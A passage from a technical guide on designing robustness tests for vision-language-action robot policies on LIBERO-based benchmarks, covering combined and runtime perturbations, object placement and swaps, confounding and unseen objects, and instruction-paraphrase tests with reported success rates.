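apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The harmonic mean is high only if both policies suffer. Degradations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. A combination that defeats one policy through some peculiar weakness therefore ranks low.

Xiao and colleagues kept the highest-ranking combination for one, two and three categories, and ran 12 policies on each of them in 270 scenarios.

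| Categories | Factors in the combination | Average retention (%) | X-VLA (%) | GR00T N1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action noise, robot's starting state | 16.5 | 52.4 | 14.1 |
| 2 | Action noise, target size, image shift, camera height | 8.5 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| 3 | Action noise, target size, image shift, background, occlusion, light direction, object colour, image noise | 2.9 | 0.9 | 7.7 |

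The ranking of policies depends on the combination. X-VLA had the best retention of all 12 policies under the first combination and one of the worst under the last. GR00T had the best retention under the last, at 7.7%, but it succeeded in only about 14% of unperturbed attempts, so its success rate under that combination was roughly one in a hundred.

Xiao and colleagues say the loss grows when the combinations span more categories. But the number of factors also grows, from two to four to eight, so the results can't show which increase is responsible. The combinations also don't build on one another, because the altered starting state appears only in the first and the altered camera height only in the second.

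The choice of combinations also limits the conclusions. Xiao and colleagues call the three combinations representative, but chose them because they greatly reduced the performance of two particular policies. This is a sensible way to search for failures, but it doesn't estimate how often a robot would fail under the mixture of changes it meets in ordinary use. It also makes the test depend on the models used to build it, much as the difficulty ranking in LIBERO-Plus does.

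They also fine-tuned π0.5 on examples of the four-factor combination, which raised its retention score on held-out scenarios by 31.8 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus's single-factor data raised it by only 10.9 points, even though that set had more successful demonstrations. This suggests that training on separate changes doesn't fully prepare a policy for combined ones. But the four-factor training set came from the same benchmark and used the same combination as the test, so its advantage doesn't come only from combining factors.

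Any combination of changes may also be harder than intended, or impossible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 20 pairs and triples of perturbations on five policies. Some had little effect, and π0.5 still succeeded in 86.3% of attempts with both degraded images and a paraphrased instruction. Others were much more damaging. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts when the fit between object and container changed and 92.5% when the object's colour changed, but in only 12.5% when both changed.

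All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on that pair of perturbations, although their scores differ widely elsewhere. A policy that could solve only one of the test's eight tasks would score 12.5%. The policies may share a weakness, but a fault that made most of the tasks impossible would produce almost the same scores. Checking each perturbation alone would not reveal this fault, so a tester has to confirm, with a scripted controller or a human operator, that the tasks are still possible with both perturbations applied.

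### Changes before and during a rollout

Most perturbations described so far are in place before the robot starts. A change can also come in the middle of an attempt, for example when someone moves the bowl as the gripper approaches it. VLA-GAUGE includes both cases and averages its scores over them. Each rollout has an equal chance of keeping its perturbation values fixed or of changing some of them at the start and after one third and two thirds of the time limit.

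LIBERO-Pro2.0 applies one change at a time in its main test. It defines 22 static perturbations, set before the rollout, and 20 runtime perturbations, triggered at a stage such as approach, grasp or placement. They cover object positions, the surroundings, camera images, action execution, the robot's state and the instruction. The main test covers many kinds of change but uses only two tasks from each LIBERO suite.

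Seven of the runtime perturbations have a static counterpart of the same kind. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the 17 policies, averaged over the four suites.

| What changes | π0.5, before | π0.5, during | OpenVLA-OFT, before | OpenVLA-OFT, during | LingBot-VA, before | LingBot-VA, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's pose | 73.3 | 50.4 | 36.2 | 5.4 | 60.4 | 52.5 |
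| Destination's pose | 64.2 | 77.9 | 26.3 | 22.5 | 56.7 | 29.2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 17.5 | 22.1 | 12.1 | 17.5 | 88.7 | 92.5 |
| Target hidden from camera | 76.7 | 92.9 | 66.3 | 95.8 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Camera position | 0.0 | 16.3 | 15.4 | 38.3 | 6.3 | 60.8 |
| Robot's state | 79.2 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 62.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 97.1 | 96.7 |

All three policies did worse when the target was moved during the attempt than when it was moved beforehand. This is consistent with a policy locating an object at the start and then failing to revise its course, as some may do. When the destination was moved during the attempt rather than beforehand, π0.5 did better and LingBot-VA did much worse. A tester therefore can't infer the result of one kind of test from the other.

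The paired tests use the same kind of disturbance, but it doesn't always last equally long. A static occluder hides the target for the whole attempt, while the runtime occluder appears and then goes away. The camera offset also lasts for the whole attempt in the static test and may be temporary in the runtime test. Runtime scores in these two rows may be higher only because the disturbance was shorter. A cleaner comparison would apply the same displacement to the same starting state and leave it in place until the end, varying only when it occurs.

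A runtime test also gives the tester a way to check whether new images affect the robot's behaviour. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, some rollouts continued to feed the policy the last image from before the change, for a period equal to one eighth of a normal attempt. When the target moved, π0.5 succeeded in 50.4% of attempts with live images and 41.3% with frozen ones. But freezing the images also lowered its success when nothing moved, from 93.3% to 86.9%. The additional benefit of live images when the target moved was thus

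(50.4 − 41.3) − (93.3 − 86.9) = 2.7 points,

which is weak evidence that π0.5 made special use of the new view. With an obstacle in the path, it did better with frozen images (41.3%) than with live ones (21.1%), so the sight of the obstacle seems to have disrupted its movement more than it helped.

A VLA model normally carries out several actions between observations. The benchmark's experiments only partly support the idea that a policy responds better when it observes more often. Across five runtime perturbations and several policies, average success was 21.6% when the robot completed each predicted chunk of actions, 24.1% when it stopped halfway to observe again, and 19.2% when it stopped after an eighth of the chunk.

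### Choosing a design by the claim

The tester should write the intended claim as a comparison between conditions, then choose the smallest design that tests all of those conditions from the same starting states.

- "Camera changes hurt this policy" needs the unperturbed scene and the camera change alone, so a single-factor test is enough.
- "This policy keeps working until the layout is rearranged" needs a cumulative test, and the claim holds only for that order and those sizes of change.
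- "This policy copes with each change but not with all of them" needs every single change and the simultaneous condition, in matched configurations.
- "A similar object does more harm when the target has moved" needs four conditions: neither change, each alone, and both. The tester can run all combinations of these two factors, at 1,600 rollouts in the example above, without doing so for the rest.
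- "This policy adjusts when the scene changes under way" needs the same change before and during the rollout, with equal size and duration, as well as the unperturbed scene.

Estimating how often the robot will fail in a particular kitchen or warehouse requires testing combinations of changes in roughly the proportions in which they occur there, which none of the four designs does.

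## Building the spatial and object levels

A useful perturbation causes a policy that replays its training movements to fail, but leaves the task possible for a policy that responds to the scene. A tester can therefore move or replace objects only within limits. For example, a replayed grasp may still catch a bowl that has moved by one centimetre, while the arm may not reach one that has moved by half a metre.

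Wang and colleagues built the LIBERO-X test scenes by reusing training scenes, adjusting them and, at higher levels, rearranging them. The policy has practised similar tasks in the same surroundings, so the comparison is fairly well controlled and an unfamiliar room cannot explain the policy's failures.

### Small shifts

The tester first looks up where the target started in the demonstrations. In LIBERO's kitchen task, the black bowl always starts inside a square about 5 centimetres wide. At level 1, the tester draws new positions for the bowl inside that square or just outside it, and does the same for the other objects.

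A policy that replays the same motion still reaches for the usual spot after the object has moved, so it succeeds only if the grasp tolerates the error. If the gripper opens 3 centimetres wider than the part it closes on, a grasp centred on the usual spot still works when the object has moved up to 1.5 centimetres sideways.

The tester can measure this tolerance directly by replaying a recorded demonstration's actions on the robot, with no camera input, and counting how often they complete the altered task. If a policy does no better than this baseline at some level, its score at that level is not evidence that it used the scene.

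A policy can beat the baseline on small shifts and still choose the wrong target, as π0.5 often did when two objects were swapped. Small shifts therefore mainly test visual control and provide a reference for the later levels.

### Wider placement without collisions

Level 2 moves objects further, so they could overlap. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues adjust the sampling radius, which is how far an object may be moved, according to how close other objects are, and keep a safety margin.

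One simple way to implement this is to treat each object as a circle seen from above. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the distance between the centres of objects *i* and *j*, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ their radii, and *m* the margin. The free gap between them is

*g*ᵢⱼ = *d*ᵢⱼ − *a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ − *m*.

If every object may move, each gets half of its smallest gap as its sampling radius:

*R*ᵢ = ½ minⱼ *g*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose a bowl of radius 6 centimetres and a plate of radius 10 centimetres have centres 30 centimetres apart, and the margin is 4 centimetres. Subtracting both radii and the margin from the distance between centres leaves 10 centimetres, so each object can move up to 5 centimetres in any direction, and the margin remains even if they move straight towards each other. The margin should be wide enough for a gripper finger, since an object that touches nothing may still be impossible to grasp.

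A replaying policy should now fail in most cases, but the failure rate depends on how the tester draws positions. If positions are spread evenly over a disc with a 5-centimetre radius around the old position, a quarter of them lie within 2.5 centimetres of it, where a replayed grasp may sometimes work. Drawing positions at a fixed distance from the old one avoids these easy cases.

The tester then checks every new layout before running a policy:

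- Reach: a scripted controller can pick up the object in its new position and take it to its destination.
- Collisions: the simulator runs for a second or so with the arm still. If an object slides, tips over or overlaps another, the tester rejects the layout.
- Visibility: at least one camera shows the target at the start.
- Starting condition: the success predicate is false before the robot moves.

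### Measuring how large a change is

Under the proximity rule, objects shift less in crowded scenes than in sparse ones. The same level can therefore mean a shift of 3 centimetres in one task and 12 in another, and LIBERO-X defines its first two levels without specifying distances. Testers need a measurable scale to compare results across tasks.

Sawada and Kasahara developed one for LIBERO-CTRL. They divide the change Δ*p*ᵢ in each parameter by a fixed scale σᵢ for that parameter, then combine the results into one normalised radius:

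*u*ᵢ = Δ*p*ᵢ / σᵢ,  *r* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …).

Their three severity levels are *r* = 2, 4 and 8. Each level has ten presets per kind of change, which all have the same *r* but combine the parameters differently. For example, swinging the camera sideways by 2.4 units and moving it away by 3.2 units gives *r* = √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4.

This table gives some of the scales, and the size of the change when a single parameter accounts for all of it.

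| Parameter | One unit (σ) | *r* = 2 | *r* = 4 | *r* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle, sideways | 3.48° | 7.0° | 13.9° | 27.9° |
| Camera distance | 6.4 cm | 12.8 cm | 25.6 cm | 51.2 cm |
| Gripper's starting position | 2.57 cm | 5.1 cm | 10.3 cm | 20.6 cm |
| Gripper's starting angle | 3.94° | 7.9° | 15.8° | 31.5° |

Sawada and Kasahara took the camera, lighting and image-quality units from physical ranges they had set in advance, and the gripper units from the spacing between LIBERO's released starting states. For errors in carrying out actions, they chose units so that the three levels push the gripper about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres off its path.

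The same *r* therefore doesn't mean the same difficulty for different kinds of change. At *r* = 8, UniVLA, another large VLA model, fell to 3.8% under camera changes but kept 88.8% under lighting changes. The scale makes changes of each kind reproducible and orders them by size, but there is no natural way to equate an amount of lighting change with an amount of camera change.

LIBERO-CTRL doesn't move the objects, but a tester can extend its method to do so. One natural unit for the shifts is the standard deviation of the starting positions in the demonstrations. For a position drawn evenly from a range 5 centimetres wide, this is 5/√12, or 1.44 centimetres. The three levels then correspond to shifts of 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 centimetres from the centre of the range.

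Rotation needs a unit from elsewhere, because the objects in the kitchen task always start at the same angle and their spread is zero. Suppose the tester sets it at 5 degrees. A mug that moves 3 centimetres one way and 4 centimetres the other, and turns by 10 degrees, has

*r* = √((3/1.44)² + (4/1.44)² + (10/5)²) ≈ 4.0.

For a round bowl, the tester should leave rotation out, since turning it changes nothing and would only inflate *r*.

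The units must be the same for every policy in the comparison. If the tester recalculated them from each policy's own training data, a policy trained on more varied data would face larger shifts at the same nominal level.

To combine this scale with the collision rule, the tester picks a value of *r*, draws directions until ten layouts pass all the checks, and stores those layouts for use with every policy. Some crowded scenes will have no valid layout at *r* = 8. The tester should drop the tasks in those scenes from all the levels being compared, because otherwise the highest level would contain only the roomier scenes.

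### Swapping objects and adding others

Level 3 changes the objects' relative positions. In LIBERO-X, the target may swap positions with a distractor (an object that the task doesn't involve) or with its destination, and new distractors may appear in the scene.

When the target and a distractor trade places, a policy that replays motions from training picks up the distractor, much as the arm took the alphabet soup in Zhou and colleagues' test. The tester can then see which object the arm took. If the target moves to an empty spot instead, the arm misses, and the tester has to infer what it was reaching for.

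A swap also moves the target a long way, often further than Level 2 does, so a policy might fail because of the distance rather than because another object is now in the target's old position. To separate these causes, the tester can move the target the same distance to an empty spot and leave its old position empty. If the policy succeeds in that test but takes the wrong object after a swap, the object in the old position is probably the cause.

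Irrelevant objects need a separate test condition. They don't affect a policy that replays a trajectory unless they stand in its path, so the policy can pass this part of the level without using the scene. LIBERO-X puts swaps and additions in the same level, so its Level 3 score can't show which of them caused a failure.

Swaps can also change which object the instruction refers to. Suppose the instruction is to take "the left bowl", and the red bowl on the left trades places with the green one on the right. The correct target is now the green bowl, but a success predicate copied from the original task still requires the red one, so it fails a robot that follows the instruction and passes one that takes the red bowl. If the two bowls were identical, the images would hardly change, but the simulator would still be tracking the wrong bowl.

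The tester can update the predicate or reword the instruction to name the red bowl by colour. Updating the predicate is usually better, because rewording adds a language change to a spatial level. The simulator should also confirm that only one object fits the phrase, and by a clear distance. If two plates are 40 and 43 centimetres from the robot, ordinary shifts in position can change which one is "the nearest plate".

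This check matters for the LIBERO-X tasks that use relative distance, such as putting a mug on the nearest plate. Wang and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in 37% of attempts at Level 1, 21% at Level 2 and none at Level 3, while GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 28%, 18% and 11%. π0.5 may have kept going to the plate that used to be nearest. But an out-of-date predicate would also give a policy a score of zero if it chose the correct new plate, and the success rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

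### Moved objects, moved cameras and moved arms

A bowl can appear in a new place in the camera image because either the bowl or the camera moved. The robot's correct response differs between the two cases, so a tester should never move both within a spatial level.

| What moves | Target's place in the fixed camera's image | Movement from the gripper's start to the target | Replaying policy |
|---|---|---|---|
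| Target | Changes | Changes | Goes to the old position |
| Fixed camera | Changes | Stays the same | Succeeds if it still recognises the scene |
| Arm's starting pose | Stays the same | Changes | Misses by about the initial offset |

The last prediction assumes that actions describe changes from the current pose.

Changing the camera or the starting pose hurt performance most in the first LIBERO-Plus analysis, so even an accidental change to either could hide the effect of moving an object. The five LIBERO-X levels exclude both changes, while LIBERO-CTRL includes them as separate kinds of change.

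A tester can use a matched pair of conditions to check how a policy locates objects. In one, all the objects move together 5 centimetres to the left. In the other, the objects stay where they are and the camera moves so that they appear about 5 centimetres further left. The images of the objects are similar, but only the first condition requires a different movement. A policy that converts image positions straight into movements will pass the first and fail the second, while one that locates objects relative to the robot, which is also visible in the image, can pass both.

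### Changing colour, texture and size

The simplest object change keeps the object's shape and replaces its surface. The object stays in place and the same grasp works, so a policy that replays learned motions succeeds as long as it recognises the situation. This tests whether the policy depends on a particular colour or pattern. If the instruction names the colour, the instruction has to change too, and the policy also needs to understand the new word.

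*The Colosseum* (2024) compared five earlier manipulation models, whose success fell by 30% to 50% across the different perturbations. Changing the target's colour caused some of the largest drops, as did changing the number of distractors and the lighting.

Colosseum V2 separately changes the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles and the object that receives it, such as the plate under a cup. Its visual changes, including those to colour and texture, reduced π0.5's performance much less than ACT's. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pre-training and the size of the image-processing network, which has about 400 million parameters in π0.5 and about 11 million in ACT.

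Changing an object's size, unlike changing its colour, alters the physical task. A larger object may not fit between the gripper's fingers or into its container, and a taller one may need a higher grasp, so a policy can recognise the object correctly and still drop it. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, π0.5 failed far more often when the fit between object and container changed than when the object's colour changed.

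A larger object can also make the task easier, as with a banana the robot has to scoop up. The table compares the average loss over the three physical changes in Colosseum V2 (the size of each object and random starting poses) with the loss from random poses alone. Both losses are percentages of the success rate without perturbations.

| Policy | Average over the three changes | Random starting poses |
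|---|---|---|
| ACT, one arm | 11.2 | 21.8 |
| ACT, two arms | 18.2 | 40.9 |
| π0.5, one arm | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| π0.5, two arms | 4.1 | 51.4 |

Random poses caused most of the loss in success. If the three changes carry equal weight, the average loss for two-armed π0.5 (last row) is so far below its loss from random poses that the two size changes must have raised success. This policy rarely succeeded even without perturbations, so a few extra successes could account for the increase. For the other three policies, the same calculation gives a combined loss of 12% to 17% from the two size changes. A larger handled object did not reduce success on average, so the size of the receiving object is the more likely cause.

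A tester should try both larger and smaller versions and report them separately, because a gain from one can cancel a loss from the other in a combined score. On a logarithmic scale, enlarging and shrinking by the same factor count as equal changes. If each unit of *r* is 0.1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, *r* = 2, 4 and 8 multiply or divide the size by about 1.15, 1.32 and 1.74.

The success predicate may also need adjusting. LIBERO-X counts an object as inside a container only if the vertical distance between the object and the container's base is below a threshold. If the simulator measures that distance from the object's centre, a tall bottle can fail the test even when it is standing correctly on the base. A quick way to catch such errors is to place each new object in its goal position by hand and check that the predicate registers success.

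### Adding confounding objects

A confounding object should share most features with the target but differ in the feature that the instruction specifies. If the instruction specifies the striped book, a plain book of the same size is a good confounder and a frying pan is a poor one.

The confounder's position also matters. If it is in the target's usual position and the target is elsewhere, a policy that replays motions from training will go to the confounder. If the confounder is in a corner of the table and the target is in its usual position, replay still works, so a high score could mean only that the policy went to the usual place. The tester should test both positions and also run the same scenes with an unrelated object of similar size in place of the confounder, to measure how much of the drop in score comes from having any extra object on the table.

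Adding confounders, which are objects similar to the target, lowers the score a policy can get by guessing. A policy that picks at random between the target and one confounder is right half the time. With two or three confounders, it is right a third or a quarter of the time.

An object's name can also cause confusion. *From Intention to Execution* includes tasks in which an orange lies near the carton of orange juice that the robot should pick up. On instructions that required common sense, a fine-tuned π0 brought its gripper close to the correct object in 89.5% of attempts without such distractors and in 38.9% with them.

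### Introducing unseen objects

An object counts as unseen if it was absent from the fine-tuning data. Nobody outside the company that trained π0 can inspect all of its original training data. *From Intention to Execution* also argues that the fine-tuning data matter more in practice, because users want to know whether a policy will handle objects they didn't record.

Whether a test object is unseen depends on the policy's training data. Several of the food packages that LIBERO-X uses as new test objects, including salad dressing, alphabet soup and tomato sauce, appear in the original LIBERO tasks, so they are not new to a policy already fine-tuned on LIBERO.

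A new object usually has a new name, appearance and shape. To find out which one causes failures, the tester needs a control object with a familiar shape. The LIBERO-X training set contains a box of cream cheese, and the test set adds butter. Putting a butter label on the cream cheese box gives the robot an unfamiliar target that it can pick up with a grasp it learned in training.

A second control places the new object, with its own shape, on a table with nothing else to pick up. The arm can't choose the wrong object there, so most failures should come from reaching, grasping or placing.

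| Condition | If recognition is the obstacle | If the new shape is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar shape, new label and name | Low success | Success near the reference |
| New shape, alone on the table | Success near the reference | Low success |
| New shape, among other objects | Low success | Low success |

The last row is the usual test with unseen objects, which can't distinguish between the explanations. In all three conditions, the tester should record which object the gripper approached and whether it grasped that object.

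### What the Level 4 results of LIBERO-X show

Level 4 of LIBERO-X includes both confounding and unseen objects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on their own demonstrations and report these success rates in per cent:

| Model | All Level 4 cases | Confounding objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| π0 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| X-VLA | 6.0 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
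| GR00T N1.5 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| π0.5 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 7.2 |

Every model did much worse with unseen objects. Wang and colleagues conclude that their varied training data made the models more robust to visual distraction, but that difficulty connecting instructions to new visual concepts still limits performance.

The table lacks the comparison needed to support the claim about distraction. Level 4 also keeps the altered layouts of Level 3, so 28.9% is π0.5's success rate with confounders and several other changes combined. Measuring how much the confounders reduced success would require testing π0.5 on the same scenes without them.

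The gap between the unseen and confounding groups has several possible causes, because the objects seem to differ in shape as well as familiarity. Many of the new test objects are books and bowls in new colours, patterns or sizes, such as a navy speckled book. Others are food packages, such as tomato sauce, popcorn and ketchup, which need a different grasp. Packages absent from training account for about 26% of the task entries for new objects in the list of test objects. If unseen and confounding cases together make up all of Level 4, the success rates imply that 22% to 28% are unseen. Because these shares are similar, the unseen group probably consists mostly of packages, and the confounding group mostly of familiar shapes with new surfaces.

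If so, the lower score for unseen objects reflects both how hard a package is to recognise and how hard it is to pick up. In one LIBERO-X example, the robot first has to put a red mug and a striped book into compartments of a desk caddy. At Level 4, it has to do the same with salad dressing and a packet of macaroni, which both have new names and new shapes.

Task length could also contribute to the gap between confounding and unseen objects. At Level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 28.5% of one-action tasks and 6.1% of two-action tasks, a difference about as large as that gap. If the unseen objects appear more often in two-action tasks, part of the gap is due to task length.

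Examples of failed rollouts partly support Wang and colleagues' reading. In three of the cases with unseen objects, π0.5 repeatedly tried to pick up things the instruction hadn't mentioned, which a difficult grasp doesn't explain. In another, it completed the first step but failed at the second, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the grasp may have been hard or that the model may have misidentified the object. Because these examples were selected, they show that π0.5 sometimes chooses the wrong object, but not how often.

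*From Intention to Execution* measured approach and grasp separately. For a fine-tuned π0, it reports the following percentages:

| Condition | Came close to the correct object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 |
| Unseen object to pick up | 93.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Unseen destination | 100 | 66.1 | 24.4 |

When the object to pick up was unseen, the approach rate fell by about 5 points and the grasp rate by about 14, which suggests that grasping was the main difficulty. But the original scenes contain only the object and its destination, so the gripper had little else to approach. The approach rate is also a lenient measure, because it counts any moment when the gripper is near the correct object. Recognition probably matters more in LIBERO-X, where the robot has to choose among several objects.

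Results from another robot suggest the same about π0.5. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tested policies on a small robot arm, found that π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures (misunderstanding the task or scene) but a relatively high rate of execution failures. However, execution failures include getting stuck in a repeated movement, so a robot that keeps grasping at the wrong object might be counted there even if its original mistake was in recognition.

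The row for unseen destinations complicates the grasping explanation. In these tasks, the robot had to pick up a familiar object, and only the destination was new. The gripper always came close to the correct object but grasped it in only 66.1% of attempts, compared with 77.8% on the original tasks. Part of that difference may come from a different mix of tasks. Still, it suggests that having something unfamiliar in view can disrupt a practised grasp, even when the robot has found the right object and the object's shape hasn't changed.

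A low success rate for the butter-labelled box would therefore not prove that the policy failed to recognise the butter. The tester would also need to see the gripper go to something else. If the gripper went to the box but fumbled the grasp, the new appearance would have disrupted control of the arm, and more training on object names would probably not help.

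## Building the instruction tests

An instruction test keeps the scene and starting state fixed and changes only the text that the policy receives, so any difference in the robot's behaviour comes from the text or from random variation between runs. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses three versions of each instruction: the original, one with a noun replaced, and a random sentence.

Changing the instruction may also change the right action. Zhou and colleagues therefore write the success predicate as a function *G*(*s*, *ℓ*) of the simulator's state *s* and the instruction *ℓ*. The table shows how four kinds of change affect the predicate in the kitchen with a black bowl, a grey bowl, a plate and a cabinet. The original instruction asks for the black bowl in the top drawer.

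| Manipulation | Example | Correct behaviour | Success predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Pull out the top drawer and set the black bowl inside" | Same as before | Unchanged |
| Goal-changing instruction | "Put the black bowl on the plate" | A different action | That of the new goal |
| Missing or random words | No text, or "seven lamp under quickly" | Undefined | None; the tester records what the robot does |
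| Ambiguous instruction | "Put a bowl away" | Any of several actions | True if any valid result holds |

The tests need instructions that change the goal as well as paraphrases. If each training scene comes with only one task, a policy can infer the task from the scene, ignore the text, and still pass every paraphrase test.

| Policy | Paraphrase | Goal-changing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the instruction | Succeeds | Succeeds |
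| Ignores the instruction | Succeeds | Fails |

Some policies recognise only the phrases they saw in training. They may fail on a paraphrased instruction but follow a new goal if its wording is familiar. The tester should word goal-changing instructions in the style of the training data, so that unfamiliar wording can't explain a failure.

### What a policy that ignores instructions can score

A scene that supports several tasks makes it harder to succeed without reading the instruction. Suppose *k* tasks are possible from the same starting state and the tester requests each equally often. A policy that ignores the instruction behaves the same way, on average, whichever task the tester requests. If *q*ᵢ is the probability that it completes task *i* within the time limit, its average success rate is

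(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ) / *k*.

The sum is the average number of these tasks that the policy completes in one rollout. If a rollout can complete only one of the tasks, the sum is at most 1 and the success rate is at most 1/*k*. If some tasks are requested more often than others, the success rate is at most the most common task's share of the requests.

A single rollout can pass two tasks that seem mutually exclusive. A bowl can't be on the plate and in the drawer at once, but a robot with enough time could put it on the plate and then in the drawer. LIBERO's success predicate has to hold at only one step, so this rollout would pass whichever of the two tasks the robot was given. The tester can detect such cases by checking every task's predicate throughout each rollout.

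Results on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, match the predicted 10%. In *LangForce* (2026), a vision-only policy succeeded in 9.8% of attempts there, compared with 97.4% for the full model. The vision-only policy still scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, where the scene identifies the task. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports a similar fall on Goal, from 95.8% to 9.2%, and losses of at most 11.2 points on the other suites.

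The baseline also casts doubt on the blank-instruction test in LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA-OFT should have fallen to about 10% on Goal, but it showed no significant loss. Some information about the task probably still reached the policy, so the test needs a check on the text the policy received.

LIBERO-X has 600 training tasks in 100 scenes. If every task gets the same number of rollouts and a policy that ignores instructions can complete only one task per scene, its highest possible success rate is the number of scenes divided by the number of tasks. This is 100/600, or 16.7%, however unevenly the tasks are spread over the scenes.

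This limit applies only if the test scenes also have six tasks each, and many seem to have fewer. Wang and colleagues list how often each success rule appears. The rule that an object must sit fully inside a container applies to 240 tasks in 40 training scenes (six per scene) and 530 tasks in 211 test scenes (about 2.5 per scene).

A likely explanation is that the test set reuses the training tasks in their original scenes, then adds new scenes for the higher levels. In the object lists, the yellow book appears in 84 tasks and 34 scenes in both sets, and several other familiar objects also have identical counts. Subtracting the training counts leaves 290 container tasks in 171 added scenes, or 1.7 per scene.

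The 16.7% limit is therefore plausible at Level 1. Success there ranges from 29.0% for OpenVLA-OFT to 65.2% for π0.5, so all five models exceed the limit, which suggests that they all use the instructions to some extent. At Levels 4 and 5, the limit could be above 50%, so comparing π0.5's 18.0% at Level 5 with 16.7% wouldn't show whether the model uses the instructions.

The limit also doesn't predict how a policy that ignores instructions will score. If such a policy has practised six tasks in similar scenes, the scene doesn't show which one the tester has chosen. A more useful reference is the score of a copy of the policy trained without instructions and run on the same test.

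### Rewording instructions in LIBERO-X

Level 5 of LIBERO-X rewords instructions in five ways. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Rewording | Example of the change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "bowl" becomes "soup bowl" | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
| Compressed wording | "left dark grey book into left caddy back" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 14.6 |
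| Changed word order | The destination comes first | 4.4 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 18.0 |
| Changed voice | "The navy speckle book should be placed…" | 5.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 10.8 | 19.6 |
| Redundant words | Adds "no additional actions are required" | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 19.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the voice does the least harm. Four of the five models get their highest or joint highest score with this change, and the fifth, GR00T, does better only with redundant words. Compressed wording is hardest for π0.5, while redundant words are hardest for OpenVLA-OFT.

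These scores also include the changes from Levels 1 to 4, and the examples come from different tasks. If each kind of rewording was used on a different set of tasks, some of the score differences could come from the tasks. A tester can remove this uncertainty by applying all five kinds of rewording to every task and starting state.

Some of the rewordings may also change the meaning. "Over the serving plate" is less precise than "on the plate", and the compressed example leaves out the verb and the word "compartment". A lower score for compressed wording could therefore come partly from missing information.

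### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes how to generate paraphrases and check them automatically. For each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, a language model wrote ten candidates for each of five types of paraphrase, with instructions to preserve every object, attribute, spatial relation and goal. A different model then judged each candidate against the original instruction. The candidate's sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, also had to have a similarity of at least 0.55 to the original's.

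The judge is necessary because a similarity threshold can miss small but important changes. "Take the left bowl" and "take the right bowl" differ by one word but call for different actions. A person should still read the accepted paraphrases while looking at the scene, since a phrase that seems clear when read alone may fit two objects on the table.

The tester should also record how far each paraphrase departs from the original. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO may replace "pick up" with "grab", while LIBERO-Plus may describe an object by its function. A single success rate for "paraphrases" could refer to either kind of change.

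### LIBERO-Para: separating action words from object words

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varies action expressions and object references independently. For example, if the original instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", then "set the bowl on the plate" rewords the action, "put the dish on the plate" rewords the object reference, and a combined paraphrase rewords both.

The full benchmark contains 870 paraphrases of the action, 259 of the object and 2,963 of both, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Paraphrases of both make up 72% of the total, and paraphrases of the object alone make up 6%. A policy could do badly on every object paraphrase with little effect on its overall score, so results for the three groups need to be reported separately.

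LIBERO-Para also weights paraphrases by difficulty, because a plain success rate gives a one-word substitution the same credit as a completely rebuilt sentence. Its metric, PRIDE, estimates difficulty from differences in keywords and sentence structure. If *d*ᵢ is the difficulty of paraphrase *i* and *s*ᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a simple weighted score of this kind is

Σ *d*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *d*ᵢ.

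Suppose a policy succeeds on a paraphrase with difficulty 0.2 and fails on one with difficulty 0.6. Its success rate is 50%, but its weighted score is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The two scores are equal if success doesn't depend on difficulty.

*CoBoVLA* (2026) compares its own policy with earlier results on the full benchmark (all values in per cent):

| Policy | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para | PRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
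| CoBoVLA | 91.4 | 81.1 | 78.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| VLA-Adapter with GSR | 98.0 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 36.1 |

GSR is an added component that separates language understanding from control, and CoBoVLA makes a similar separation. The two versions of VLA-Adapter score almost the same on the original instructions but differ by 24.6 points on paraphrases. VLA-Adapter's PRIDE score is well below its success rate, so its failures are concentrated on the harder paraphrases. CoBoVLA's PRIDE score and success rate are close, but it ran each paraphrase only once, while the other results are averages of five runs.

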